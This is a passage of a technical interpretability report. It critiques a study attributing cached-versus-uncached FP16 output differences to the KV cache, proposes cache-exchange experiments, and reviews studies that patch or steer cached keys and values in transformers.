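Separating an ordinary interaction from an unnatural state is harder, and both can be present at once. For single vectors, Grant and colleagues suggest finding the natural vectors nearest to the patched one, fitting a flat surface through them and isolating the part of the patched vector that lies off it. They then add this part to many other natural vectors. If the output never changes by more than a set tolerance, they count the unnatural part as harmless. They call the test approximate, since a dormant change may affect the output only in a context that the researcher didn't try.

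When a patch combines a complete vector with the cache from a different run, a more direct test is to look for an ordinary prompt that produces a similar combination. If an ordinary run with g near −1 and x near 1 also gives an output near −1, the negative recovery reflects how the model normally combines the two values. If no such prompt turns up, one can at least compare the vectors in the layers above the patch with those from ordinary runs.

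## The argument that rounding differences reside in the cache

Chodavarapu and Xu obtained their negative recoveries in a study of whether a model writes the same text with and without a cache. They report that the two texts always differ in FP16, attribute the difference to rounding, and conclude that the rounding errors reside in the key-value cache. A comparison with a more precise number format gives good evidence that rounding causes some of the differences. But their patch could not have corrected most of the generated steps, and the largest differences they report are far too large to come from rounding.

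Chodavarapu and Xu acknowledge that they did not patch the cache. The other objections to their argument in this section are this report's own, based on the paper's figures, its description of its methods, and how transformers compute. The paper links to no code, so some of these objections remain open.

### Why the two runs round differently

The order of addition affects rounding more in BF16, a 16-bit format with coarser steps than FP16. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078, so adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, and then adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half a step, so adding their sum to 1 gives 1.0078. FP16 has steps one eighth as large, and the same two orders give 1.0049 and 1.0039.

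A GPU normally adds in the same order each time it repeats an operation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. The order can change, however, with the number of rows that the GPU multiplies at once. With many rows, each processor core can compute whole sums. With one row, most cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between cores and combine the parts. In another test, Thinking Machines multiplied a row alone and then as one of 2,048 rows, and the results differed by up to 1,669. (The partial sums reached about a billion, so the relative error was small.)

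A cached decoding step processes only the newest token's row, while an uncached step processes a row for every token so far. Because of this, rounding can make the newest token's residual vector, key and value differ in their last digits between the two runs. The cached run then reuses its rounded key and value at every later step.

Caching does not change the results if the arithmetic is done in the same order. *AnchorKV* (2026) rebuilt keys and values for Mistral-7B-v0.3, one of the models in Chodavarapu and Xu's study, using the same low-level processor routine and the same text chunks as the original pass. The rebuilt entries matched the originals bit for bit in all 32 layers, and the resulting logits were also identical.

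Programmers had noticed the effect before. In the forum thread *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False*, a user printed a model's scores in FP32 with and without a cache. The scores were equal for the first token, which comes from prefill, and about 0.0001 apart for the second. A user in another thread, *Outputs change if re-using KVCache (past_key_values) for model.forward and generation*, found that greedy decoding gave different answers and suspected the same cause, especially in 16-bit formats.

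### What Chodavarapu and Xu did

The main experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-2B on 700 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. For each problem, Chodavarapu and Xu generated up to 128 tokens both with and without a cache. They used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and two kinds of random sampling, each with five seeds. The cached and uncached texts differed in all 31,500 pairs. The mean KL divergence between the two runs' next-token distributions was between 10.68 and 12.83 nats, depending on the model and the decoding method.

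They then compared FP16 with FP32, which keeps about seven significant digits instead of three. Over 600 problems per model and 32 tokens per problem, the mean divergence between cached and uncached runs was about 0.11 in FP16 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ in FP32. In FP32, caching changed none of the tokens.

The patching experiment used the 600 problems per model with the highest divergence, which excluded only the lowest seventh of the original 700. The cached run was the donor and the uncached run the recipient. They overwrote the recipient's hidden states at decoding step 0, at one layer or at all layers together, and ran 32 steps per problem. These are the recoveries, measured by KL divergence:

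| | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers, median | +0.08% | −8.83% | +5.75% |
| All layers together, mean | −5.34% | −2.56% | −2.88% |

The median over all single-layer patches was −0.019%. Individual layers in LLaMA-2 ranged from −107% to +56%. Gemma's median was between 5.73% and 5.85% at each of its 26 layers.

Chodavarapu and Xu describe this as a failure to recover the cache-free trajectory. But the cached run was the donor, so a successful patch would have moved the uncached run towards the cached one.

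### The inference and its premises

The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The cached and uncached runs differ only through rounding.
2. The errors that matter are either in the residual stream or in the cache.
3. The patch replaced the whole residual stream for as long as the measurement lasted.
4. If the errors were in the residual stream, this patch would have brought the outputs together.

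Because the outputs did not converge after patching, Chodavarapu and Xu infer that the errors must be in the cache. They call this an elimination argument and write that it "does not directly prove that it resides in the KV cache". The experiment they most want to see is direct patching of the cache. In their abstract, they are less cautious and present the failed patch as locating the cause.

A rounding error need not come from state stored in the residual stream or the cache. Rounding happens in operations, and some of these take place after the model has read the cache, such as the sum over values in attention and the final multiplication that produces the logits.

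Patching an uncached run is also an odd way to look for a cause in the cache. The recipient has no stored keys and values and computes them all from residual vectors in the current pass, so a patch on every position would also have changed the keys and values in the layers above. Chodavarapu and Xu don't say which positions they overwrote, but they probably patched only the newest token's position, because a cached decoding step produces hidden states for that token only.

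### What a patch at step 0 can change

According to the paper, the distance between the two runs' hidden states during prefill is exactly zero at every layer. Step 0 therefore can't be prefill, because copying identical values would give a recovery of exactly 0% on every problem. It must be the first step after prefill, when the model processes the first generated token.

Chodavarapu and Xu attribute the divergence to rounding errors that accumulate in the cache as each decoding step writes to it. At step 0 this accumulation has not begun, and the cache holds only the prompt's keys and values. At most, the uncached run may round those entries differently when it recomputes them in a pass one token longer.

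Yet the median position at which the two texts first differed was 0. In at least half of the pairs, the texts parted before errors from decoding could accumulate in the cache. (If position 0 instead means the token chosen from prefill, the result is harder still to explain, because identical hidden states should lead to the same token.)

The paper doesn't report a final-layer check, which should give full recovery at step 0 apart from rounding in the final multiplication. Patching all layers together should give the same result on every problem as patching the last layer alone, because the last layer's vector determines the logits and an uncached run keeps no other internal values for the next step. For Gemma, the median is +5.7% or more at each single layer, while the mean with all layers patched is −2.88%. A median and a mean can differ like this, but comparing the two patches problem by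 problem would be a quick test of the code.

Before step 1, the uncached run discards everything the patch changed except the emitted token. The expected recovery depends on how Chodavarapu and Xu averaged the divergence and which tokens they fed to the later steps, but they specify neither.

| What the score covers | Expected recovery if the last-layer patch works |
|---|---|
| Step 0 only | about 100% |
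| 32 steps, with the same fixed tokens before and after patching | about 3%, if all steps diverge equally |
| 32 steps, with the patched run continuing from its own tokens | large wherever the texts first differed at step 0 |

If the tokens are fixed, the other 31 steps would give a null result wherever the cause was. If the patched run instead continues from its own tokens, it should usually emit the donor's token at step 0. The patched and donor runs would then continue from the same text, differing only by rounding, and most of the divergence should disappear.

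The reported means of −2.6% to −5.3% fit none of these cases. The patch may not have reached the last layer's output, or the donor's vector may have come from a different position. Or one of the two generation programs may have a lasting fault, in which case correcting the first token would help little because the program would go wrong again at the next step.

Gemma's even recovery across layers is suspicious for a similar reason. Chodavarapu and Xu attribute it to the model's hidden states differing by similar amounts at every layer. But a patch's effect normally varies with depth, and for step 0, patching the top layer should give full recovery. The equal scores could mean that every patch led to the same first token, or they could reflect a difference between the patched and unpatched programs that is unrelated to the donor's values. Writing the recipient's own values back would distinguish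 these two explanations.

### Differences too large for rounding

The main experiment and the FP32 comparison both include FP16 runs of the same three models on the same benchmark, but the results are very different.

| | Main experiment | FP16 runs in the FP32 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per output | up to 128 | 32 |
| Mean KL divergence | 10.68–12.83 | 0.112–0.122 |
| Changed tokens | in every pair of texts | flip rate of 1.03–1.15% |

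The paper doesn't define the flip rate in the second experiment. It is probably the share of decoding steps at which the token changed. It can't be the share of the 600 problems with a changed token, because 1.15% of 600 is 6.9, which isn't a whole number. If each step had a 1.15% chance of changing the token, half of the pairs would differ by about the 60th token and 77% by the 128th. In the main experiment, all of the pairs differed, and the median first difference was at the first step.

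The claim that FP32 reduces the divergence by eight orders of magnitude comes from dividing a divergence of about 10 in the main experiment by the FP32 divergence in the comparison experiment. Within the comparison experiment, FP32 reduces the divergence by a factor of four to five million, which is still decisive.

The larger figure does not appear to be a total over steps. Chodavarapu and Xu define their measure as a mean over steps and say that a value above 10 shows a substantial shift in probability at every step. A total would be an innocent explanation for the figure's size, since a divergence of 0.11 per step adds up to about 14 over 128 steps, close to the reported range, but it would not explain the 100% rate.

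More likely, most steps in the main experiment compared runs that had already emitted different tokens. Once one text begins "She sold" and the other "First, we", their next-token distributions have little in common. The smaller experiment supports this explanation. Dividing its mean divergence by its flip rate gives 10 to 11 nats per changed token, as if the runs agreed almost perfectly on 99% of steps and had already produced different text on the rest.

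When rounding changes the token, the divergence should be much smaller. Yuan and colleagues give an example in BF16. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.002 nats.

The hidden states also look like those of different texts. At decoding step 1, the cosine similarity between cached and uncached states in the first layer was 0.49 for LLaMA-2 and 0.015 for Mistral (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Chodavarapu and Xu measured an average rounding error of only 0.036% in a single attention sum, which could hardly change a vector's direction that much in one layer. But for most texts, the cached and uncached outputs had already diverged at step 0, so the two runs were processing different tokens at step 1.

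Other comparisons support this reading. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models in FP16 and in BF16. Switching between these formats should be a harsher change than turning the cache on or off because it also rounds the weights differently. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the cosine similarity at the first generated token never fell below 0.99992. *RelayCaching* (2026) found that cached entries written during decoding align closely with those from a full prefill. Replacing the text with random tokens brought the cosine similarity of the values close to zero.

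### How often rounding changes a text

Yuan and colleagues measured how 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size affected greedy decoding. The table lists their results and those of Du and colleagues alongside the cached and uncached runs of Chodavarapu and Xu.

| What changed between runs | Model | Token limit | Problems with differing texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache on or off, in FP16 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 128 | 100% |
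| FP16 or BF16 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 256 | 49% |
| FP16 or BF16 | TinyLlama-1.1B | 256 | 59% |
| 12 hardware and batch settings, in BF16 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32,768 | over 90% |
| The same 12 settings, in FP32 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32,768 | 2.2% |

Rounding can change most texts if they are long enough, but the change usually appears late. Du and colleagues report a median first difference after 34 to 50 tokens for models outside the Qwen family. In TinyLlama, the first token was the same on all 100 prompts. Some Qwen models diverged on every prompt, often within a few tokens, but those models also had invalid numbers inside them in FP16, which is a numerical failure rather than ordinary rounding.

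Reinforcement learning research gives another estimate, because training often uses one program to generate text and another to recompute its probabilities. *Relax* (2026) reports an average gap in log-probability of 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16 for Qwen3-4B. If errors on other tokens are similar, the FP16 gap corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly a millionth of a nat. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends FP16 because its finer rounding steps remove most of the differences between the two programs.

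In eight of Chodavarapu and Xu's nine conditions, models solved more problems with the cache than without it. Under greedy decoding, for example, Mistral solved 6.6% with the cache and 2.0% without. Chodavarapu and Xu see this as a systematic bias of the execution path, but rounding should help about as often as it hurts. When Du and colleagues compared formats on Qwen2.5-3B, 19 of 100 answers changed between right and wrong, with nine correct only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. Mistral's threefold advantage with the cache looks more like the result of a fault in the code for the uncached runs than an effect of rounding.

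Such faults do occur. In *use_cache=False changes behavior*, edmond reported that a model on Hugging Face gave wrong output unless the cache was turned off, and later noted that a code change was addressing the problem. The cached run was at fault in that case, whereas the lower accuracy in Chodavarapu and Xu's experiment would point to the uncached run. The perfect agreement in FP32 is evidence against a fault in the code they used for that comparison, but their FP16 runs in the same comparison also showed only small differences. The main experiment may have used different code or settings.

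### Cause and location

The FP32 comparison is the strongest part of the paper. Raising the precision removed the changed tokens, so the changes required limited precision. Fixing the order of operations has a similar effect without changing the number format. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made two programs compute in exactly the same way in BF16, and the KL divergence between them fell to zero.

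Neither result shows where the errors are, because FP32 increases the precision of the cached entries, the residual vectors, the attention sums and the final multiplication together. A more selective test would store the cache in FP32 and keep everything else in FP16. Chodavarapu and Xu suggested this as a possible remedy but did not try it.

Du and colleagues exchanged caches between a BF16 run and an FP16 run of TinyLlama. They took 59 prompts on which the runs chose different tokens, stopped just before the first difference, and gave each run the other's cache for one step. The BF16 run switched to the other run's token on 47.5% of prompts, and the FP16 run on 35.6%. On the remaining prompts, each run kept its own choice. They conclude that the cache is a partial cause of the difference.

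A second test, consistent with this, recomputed the whole text in one pass in each format, without any stored entries from earlier steps. The formats still chose different tokens on 34 of the 59 prompts, so over half of the differences did not require an accumulated cache.

However, the exchange was not compared with equally large random changes to the cache, which might also have switched the token on close to half of the prompts. On 30 of the 59 prompts, the two leading tokens had exactly equal logits in BF16, so almost any disturbance could have changed which one was chosen. The 47.5% result therefore shows that the choice was sensitive to the cache, but not that the donor's particular errors determined it.

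A patch between number formats can fail to restore a token even at the top of the network. In the same paper, Du and colleagues took the 34 prompts where the difference survived recomputation and copied the vector after the final normalisation from the FP16 run into the BF16 run. The BF16 run switched to the FP16 run's token on 70.6% of them, kept its own on 20.6% and chose a third token on 8.8%. The researchers attribute the kept tokens to the last multiplication, which the BF16 run still did in BF16. The cut-set guarantee doesn't apply to this patch because the computation after it differed between the runs. Between cached and uncached runs in FP16, the effect of any such difference should be tiny in KL divergence, although the choice between nearly tied tokens could still change.

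### The cache exchange that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment must compare the cached and uncached runs on the same text. The researcher fixes a continuation for each prompt, feeds it token by token to both runs in FP16, and records the KL divergence at each step. If the divergence falls to a small fraction of a nat, the earlier values above 10 came from comparing different texts. If it stays above 10 in both FP16 and FP32, one of the programs has a bug. In either case, only the small difference caused by rounding remains to be located.

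At a chosen step, the researcher saves the keys and values of all earlier positions at every layer from both the cached and uncached runs, then swaps the two sets. In the uncached run, the researcher must overwrite the recomputed entries at each layer before attention uses them. Each run otherwise processes the newest token as before, and the hypotheses predict different outputs.

| Source of the difference | Cached run with recomputed entries | Uncached run with stored entries |
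|---|---|---|
| Stored entries | matches the uncached output | matches the cached output |
| Processing of the newest token | keeps the cached output | keeps the uncached output |
| Both | usually moves part of the way | usually moves part of the way |

The two exchanges and the two ordinary runs also provide the four outputs needed to measure an interaction. Repeating the exchange at steps 0, 8, 32 and 127 would test whether errors accumulate in the cache. If they do, swapping the entries should have almost no effect at step 0 and a growing effect later.

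The differences will be small, so the experiment has to measure the noise. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) offers a suitable design. It decodes three times from one cache, builds three caches independently by each of two methods, and compares all nine pairs across the methods. This separates a real difference between the methods from variation in decoding and in building a cache. The exchange also needs a control in which the cache entries are changed randomly by the same amount as the real difference. The test on TinyLlama lacked this control.

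A final control is to run both modes with the same order of operations, as *AnchorKV* did for Mistral. All four outputs should then be identical to the last bit. If they still differ, the order of addition is not the whole cause.

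## Patching cached keys and values directly

In a cache exchange, a researcher replaces selected keys or values in one run's cache with those from another run, then has the model process the same next token with each cache. This directly tests whether the cache carries a difference. Chodavarapu and Xu's FP16 study does not include this test. Other researchers have used exchanges and related patches to trace effects to particular layers, positions and heads.

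### How to exchange two caches

A typical exchange has five steps:

1. Run the model on donor and recipient prompts with the same number of tokens and save both caches.
2. Choose the layers, positions and heads, and decide whether to exchange keys, values or both.
3. Write the donor's chosen entries into a copy of the recipient's cache, using a fresh copy for each test.
4. Process the same next token with the altered cache and with both original caches. No other patch should be active.
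5. Repeat the exchange in the opposite direction.

The past can also affect the output through the text the model has already written, but giving both runs the same next token removes that route. Three controls then test the code. The first exchanges every cache entry that differs, and because the runs now differ only in their caches, this must reproduce the donor's output exactly. The second writes the recipient's own entries back, and the third exchanges entries at a position where the two runs agree, such as a token before the first difference. These last two exchanges must change nothing. A partial exchange also needs a comparison with random changes of the same size, as in the rounding experiments.

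Patching the cache directly can be more selective than patching the residual stream during prefill, because overwriting one stored entry leaves the others unchanged. But the resulting mixed cache may be one that no prompt would produce, so the problem of unnatural states applies here too.

Three details of the model can spoil the alignment:

- **Rotary positions.** The stored key usually includes the rotation for its position. A key copied from position 12 to position 15 keeps the rotation for position 12, so the model scores it as if the token were three places further back. Rotating the key by the angle for three more places corrects this, and the value needs no correction. Both entries still reflect the text that came before them in the donor's prompt.
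- **Shared heads.** Where several query heads share a key and a value, exchanging one cached entry affects all of them. To test a single head, the researcher has to patch that head's output or substitute the entry in that head's computation only.
- **Tokenisation.** The same text can produce different tokens when a program splits it. In the forum thread *KV Graft Steering*, a guide text and a question had 60 tokens when tokenised together and 62 when tokenised separately. Moving a space from the end of the guide to the start of the question fixed the mismatch. The post recommends the same check for identical tokens as Pustovit.

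The same post warns against zeroing keys to remove tokens. A zero key gives a score of 0, and exp(0) is 1, so the token still receives attention. If two tokens each have a score of −2, each has a weight of 50%, and zeroing the first token's key raises its weight to 88%. To remove a token, the researcher has to mask it.

### Where attention goes and what it delivers

An attention head's query and keys determine how much weight each earlier token gets, and the values determine what the head receives from it. Suppose a head reads two earlier tokens, and the second always has a value of 0. The first has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 10 in the donor run, and a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 in the recipient run. The query is the same in both runs.

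| Entries exchanged | Weight on first token | Its value | Head output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Keys | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 23% |
| Values | 0.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 43% |
| Keys and values | 0.9 | 10 | 9.0 | 100% |

The separate recoveries add up to only 66%, because the head multiplies weights by values. The remaining 34% is an interaction.

The cache doesn't store attention weights. A patch on the new token's residual vector can change them through the query but not through the past keys. A different query can sometimes make up for different keys. But suppose the donor run gives the first of two earlier tokens a higher attention weight than the second, and the recipient's stored keys for those tokens are identical. Every query then gives both tokens the same score, so no patch on the new token's residual vector below this layer can restore the difference. Replacing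 the recipient's keys with the donor's would restore it.

Some patches freeze the attention weights and replace only the content that the head receives. Exchanging keys then has no effect by construction, and exchanging keys and values together in the example gives 5.0 instead of 9.0. A null result for keys under frozen weights is therefore not evidence about their importance. The advantage of freezing is that the head's output becomes a plain weighted sum, so the contributions of different positions add up exactly. A patch that recomputes the weights measures the effects of changed weights and changed content together.

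Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, used both kinds of patch to study how models retrieve a word from earlier in a text. To find the heads that copy the word, they changed the words available for retrieval and kept the attention weights fixed. To find the heads that select its position, they swapped which cue went with which word, patched the position making the query and let the attention weights change. In all eight combinations of model, training run and layer, the two tests had their largest effect in the same head. That head did not always have the largest attention weight, so attention weights alone are a poor guide to what a head does.

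### A second digit that depends on the cache

Huang and Liu changed Qwen3-4B's answer from 17 to 15 on the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." During prefill, they raised the activation of one neuron in layer 29's MLP from −9.86 to −8.04 at the last position before the answer. The edited and unedited runs both began their answer with 1 and processed that digit with no edit active, so only the cache could make the next digit differ.

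The location of the edit determines which cached entries can differ. Attention comes before the MLP within a layer, so layer 29 had already computed its key and value at that position before the edit. The edit could change only the entries at the same position in layers 30 to 35, the last six in the model. Huang and Liu checked the saved tensors and found all the others unchanged.

The three standard controls gave the expected results. Exchanging keys and values in all six layers exactly reproduced the other run's next-token distribution and the rest of its answer. Self-exchanges and exchanges at the preceding position changed nothing.

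Huang and Liu then exchanged two layers at a time. They measured the log-probability of 7 minus that of 5, which is positive when the model favours 17 over 15. Layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect:

| Cache used to process the 1 | Margin for 7 over 5 (nats) | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | +0.390 | 17 |
| Edited | −0.030 | 15 |
| Unedited, with edited entries in layers 32–33 | +0.104 | 17 |
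| Edited, with unedited entries in layers 32–33 | +0.257 | 17 |

Both exchanges close about 68% of the 0.420-nat gap between the two runs, but only the exchange in the edited run changes the answer, because that run starts much closer to zero. It needs to move 0.030 nats, or 7% of the gap, to return to 17, while the unedited run needs to move 0.390 nats, or 93%, to reach 15.

Layers 30–31 and 34–35 had smaller effects, but each pair was also enough to restore 17. No pair was enough to produce 15. Counting changed answers would therefore suggest that every pair carries the effect in one direction and none does in the other, whereas the margins give a consistent result in both directions.

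Within layers 32 and 33, exchanging only the values closed about 54% of the gap, and exchanging only the keys closed about 14%. These add up to the 68% closed by exchanging both, so there is little sign of the interaction seen in the toy example. The values accounted for most of the joint effect, but fell just short of the 80% share that Huang and Liu had set in advance as their threshold for dominance.

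Swapping values in layer 32 changes the new token's residual vector and therefore its query in layer 33, which can alter the attention weights there. Reading the 54% as delivered content and the 14% as a change in where attention goes is therefore too simple.

### Head 26 and the MLPs above it

To find the heads that read the changed values, Huang and Liu took the edited run's cache and replaced only its values in layers 32 and 33 with unedited ones. They recorded each attention head's output with this mixed cache, then copied selected outputs into the edited run, which kept its own cache. Layer 33 contributed more than layer 32, and one head in layer 33 contributed noticeably more than the others.

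| Outputs copied into the edited run | Margin for 7 over 5 (nats) | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.030 | | 15 |
| Head 26 of layer 33 | +0.123 | +0.153 | 17 |
| The other 31 heads of layer 33 | +0.004 | +0.034 | 17 |

Head 26 accounts for about 82% of the effect of all the heads in layer 33, but closes only 36% of the original gap between the runs. The other 31 heads together close 8%, which still restores 17.

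Huang and Liu's control, head 0, provides only limited evidence that head 26 is special. Copying head 0's output changed the margin by less than 0.0001 nats, but the change to its output was only 4.4% as large as the change to head 26's, so a much smaller effect was to be expected. Huang and Liu also did not test every other head that shares keys and values with head 26.

Effects after layer 33 are harder to predict from the patch. Copying head 26 and copying the other 31 heads changed the residual stream by almost the same amount (vectors of length 1.74 and 1.73), and each contributed about 0.02 nats directly to the margin. Yet the final effect of copying head 26 was 4.5 times as large.

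The MLPs in the last two layers produced most of this difference. Huang and Liu repeated both patches while holding the two MLP outputs at their values from the edited run without a head patch. The gap between the two effects fell from 0.119 to 0.0025 nats. On a second prompt, holding the MLP outputs fixed reversed the order, and the other 31 heads had a slightly larger effect. A head's effect therefore depends on how later layers respond to it, even when its direct contribution is the same.

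### One near-tie

Huang and Liu chose their main prompt after seeing the results of 199 earlier measurements, because it was the only case in which an edit had changed the most likely answer. The margin between the answers 17 and 15 was 0.39 nats, whereas the median margin across their 18 prompts was 19.8 nats and every other prompt had a margin of at least 3. With such a small margin, a slight change can alter the answer. When they made the original edit 5% stronger, the same patch on layer 33, in the direction that restores the edited run's outputs, gave 15 instead of 17.

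On the prompt "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive.", the stronger edit reduced the margin from 10.93 to 10.57. That change is nearly as large as on the main prompt, but it is only 3% of the margin, and the answer stayed at 17. As before, copying head 26's output moved the margin in the expected direction.

They later tried 12 new wordings. Only one qualified for patching, mainly because of the requirement that the model choose 17 by itself. On that prompt, holding the two late MLPs fixed removed most of the difference between head 26 and the other heads, as before, and the answer remained 17.

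The cache must have carried the edit, because the architecture has no other route once the first digit is the same. The evidence for the path through head 26 comes from three prompts in one model, and the comparisons between pairs of layers and between keys and values come from one prompt.

Another experiment in the paper used a natural difference between runs instead of an edited neuron. An earlier number in the context was 17 in one run and 23 in the other, and Huang and Liu fixed the first digit of the model's next number. Swapping the earlier number's cached keys and values across layers recovered 75% and 90% of the effect in two measurements based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. In related tests, swapping the steering neuron's activation recovered about 0.1%. The two tests used different prompts and outcomes, so the ratio between their results means little. Still, the earlier number's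 cached entries carried much of its effect, while the neuron that could push the model from 17 to 15 carried almost none.

### The key at an earlier word

Keys matter far more than values in the retrieval task that Cheng and colleagues studied. After reading "Anna Oslo", a model can complete a later "Anna" with "Oslo". An early layer first carries information about "Anna" to the position of "Oslo", and a later attention layer puts it into the key there. When "Anna" appears again, its query matches that key, and a head in that layer copies "Oslo" from the value.

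Cheng and colleagues studied models that combined full attention with recurrent layers or sliding-window attention. They disrupted the early stage at the position of "Oslo" and measured how much this reduced the right answer's lead over a distractor. They then restored one undisturbed vector at a time in the later attention layer.

| Model | Lead lost | Regained by the key | Regained by the value | Regained by the query |
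|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, 79M parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | at most 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Trained from scratch, 318M parameters | 2.22 | 1.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Across the seven settings in the main comparison, patching the key recovered between 83% and 100% of the loss. The 83% figure is the least certain because it adds the gains from separate patches in two layers, and patching both layers together might give a different total. Patching a single layer of the same 318-million-parameter model recovered 80.5% on a different measure.

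Patching the query and patching the value both recovered nothing, but probably for different reasons. The disruption happened at an earlier position, just before the attention layer, so the final "Anna" would have had nearly the same query in both runs. The null result for the value is more informative, because the disruption did change the residual vector at "Oslo" and therefore the value there. The changed value could apparently still produce "Oslo" once the model attended to that position.

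A patch on the current hidden state would fail here because the fault is in the key at "Oslo", which a patch at the later position cannot change. The later "Anna" already has a suitable query.

Values mattered more than keys in the 17-and-15 case, but here almost only the keys mattered. The results differ because Cheng and colleagues damaged the information that determines where the model attends, so restoring the value could do little.

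### Keys and values along one route

Replacing a cached key and value changes them for every later token that reads them. A narrower patch supplies the donor's key and value to only some of those tokens. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used this narrower patch on small transformers trained to extract digits in other number bases. Each prompt contains a number N, a base B and a digit position D. For example, 255 in base 16 has the digit 15 at both position 0 and position 1.

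The obvious calculation is to divide N by B to the power D, round down and take the remainder after division by B. Linear probes seemed to support this, since a probe could read the quotient from the residual vectors at the D token with an R² of 0.96 (where 1 is perfect). Darade and Thorat then tested whether the answer positions used this information. They computed keys and values at the D token from a donor prompt and supplied them, at every layer, only to the positions that write the answer, leaving the recipient's residual vectors at D unchanged.

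| Donor prompt differs in | Recipient's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotient depends on all three numbers, but only changing D had any effect. The last row is the positive control for the null result. It uses the same recipient prompts and the same patch, and shows that patching through this route can change the answer.

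Two explanations for the null results remain. The scoring counts complete answers, so it would miss small shifts in the logits. The answer positions might also have read N and B directly from their own tokens, which could hide a second copy at D. The second explanation is less likely to matter because, in another experiment, Darade and Thorat blocked most attention routes, including those that bring N and B to the D token, and the models still answered 93.4% of new questions correctly. They could therefore do most of the task without any quotient at D.

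Patching a single layer was less reliable. When donors differed only in D, patching layer 1 produced the donor's answer in 67.6% of cases on average, with rates from 42.7% to 81.1% across three separately trained models.

The probes detected the quotient, but later positions seem to make little use of it. The same seems true of the rhymes that probes detected at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

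### Cached results at filler tokens

Some large models answer more accurately when the prompt contains meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Accuracy rose from 54% without dots to about 72% with 100 or more. The dots are the same for every question, so any question-specific information at their positions must come from the model's computation there.

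Brauer and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of questions. The questions in each pair had the same number to add but different facts. They ran prefill on both questions, copied the keys and values at the filler positions from one run (the donor) to the other at every layer, and let the model produce its next token. With 100 filler dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the next token, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases.

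A second version of the test used small systems of equations, where the model has to calculate every intermediate value from the prompt. Over 409 pairs, the donor's answer rose in rank from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, but it produced the donor's answer in only 6.4% of all cases. Most changes therefore damaged the calculation without replacing it with the donor's.

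The rank of the donor's answer is a sensitive measure, but that answer could rise along with many other numbers if the transplant only made the model less confident in its own sum. Also ranking the answer to a third, unrelated sum would show how much of the rise is specific to the donor. The cases where the model gave the donor's exact answer are better evidence.

Testing particular positions gives even more convincing evidence. The model had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, with 50 filler dots before the answer. Brauer and colleagues first converted the hidden states at each dot into token predictions and noted where the first or second number often appeared. They then swapped different groups of positions between questions that shared one of the two elements.

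| Number that differs | Positions exchanged | Places the donor's answer rose | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | 12 where it often appeared | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | the other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | all 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | 16 where it often appeared | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | the other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Exchanging 12 positions had over five times the effect of exchanging the other 41, so the number of positions exchanged doesn't explain the result. The separate effects of the two patches sum to 77 places, compared with 70 for exchanging both sets together, because changes in rank don't add and the later computation isn't linear.

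Complete switches to the donor's answer were rare, as one would expect, since the patched filler entries do not cover every route from the recipient's question to the answer. The answer position can still read the question directly, although most of the attention it used to give the question moves to the dots. Tokens between the dots and the answer may also already hold copies of the recipient's results from prefill.

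### One edit and hundreds of later tokens

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* shows how long the effect of a single edit can last. The method computes the average difference in keys and values at the last prompt token between prompts whose worked examples include reasoning steps and prompts whose examples give only the answers. It then adds multiples of these averages to a new prompt's cache at every layer and makes no further changes during generation.

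By the end of prefill, the model has already predicted its first output token, so editing the cache then is too late to affect that token. The method therefore adds a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt. When the model processes this token, it reads the edited cache entry at the preceding position.

After this one edit, the average answer became much longer in all six models tested:

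| Model | No edit | Prompt to think step by step | One cache edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 74 tokens | 195 | 294 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 100 | 168 | 225 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 122 | 162 | 291 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 160 | 181 | 285 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 156 | 175 | 297 |
| Phi-4-mini | 108 | 211 | 329 |

The edit also affected style. With vectors made from "Step 1, Step 2" examples, 95% of a small model's answers followed that format. The rate was only 15% for a rarer format with labelled premises and inferences.

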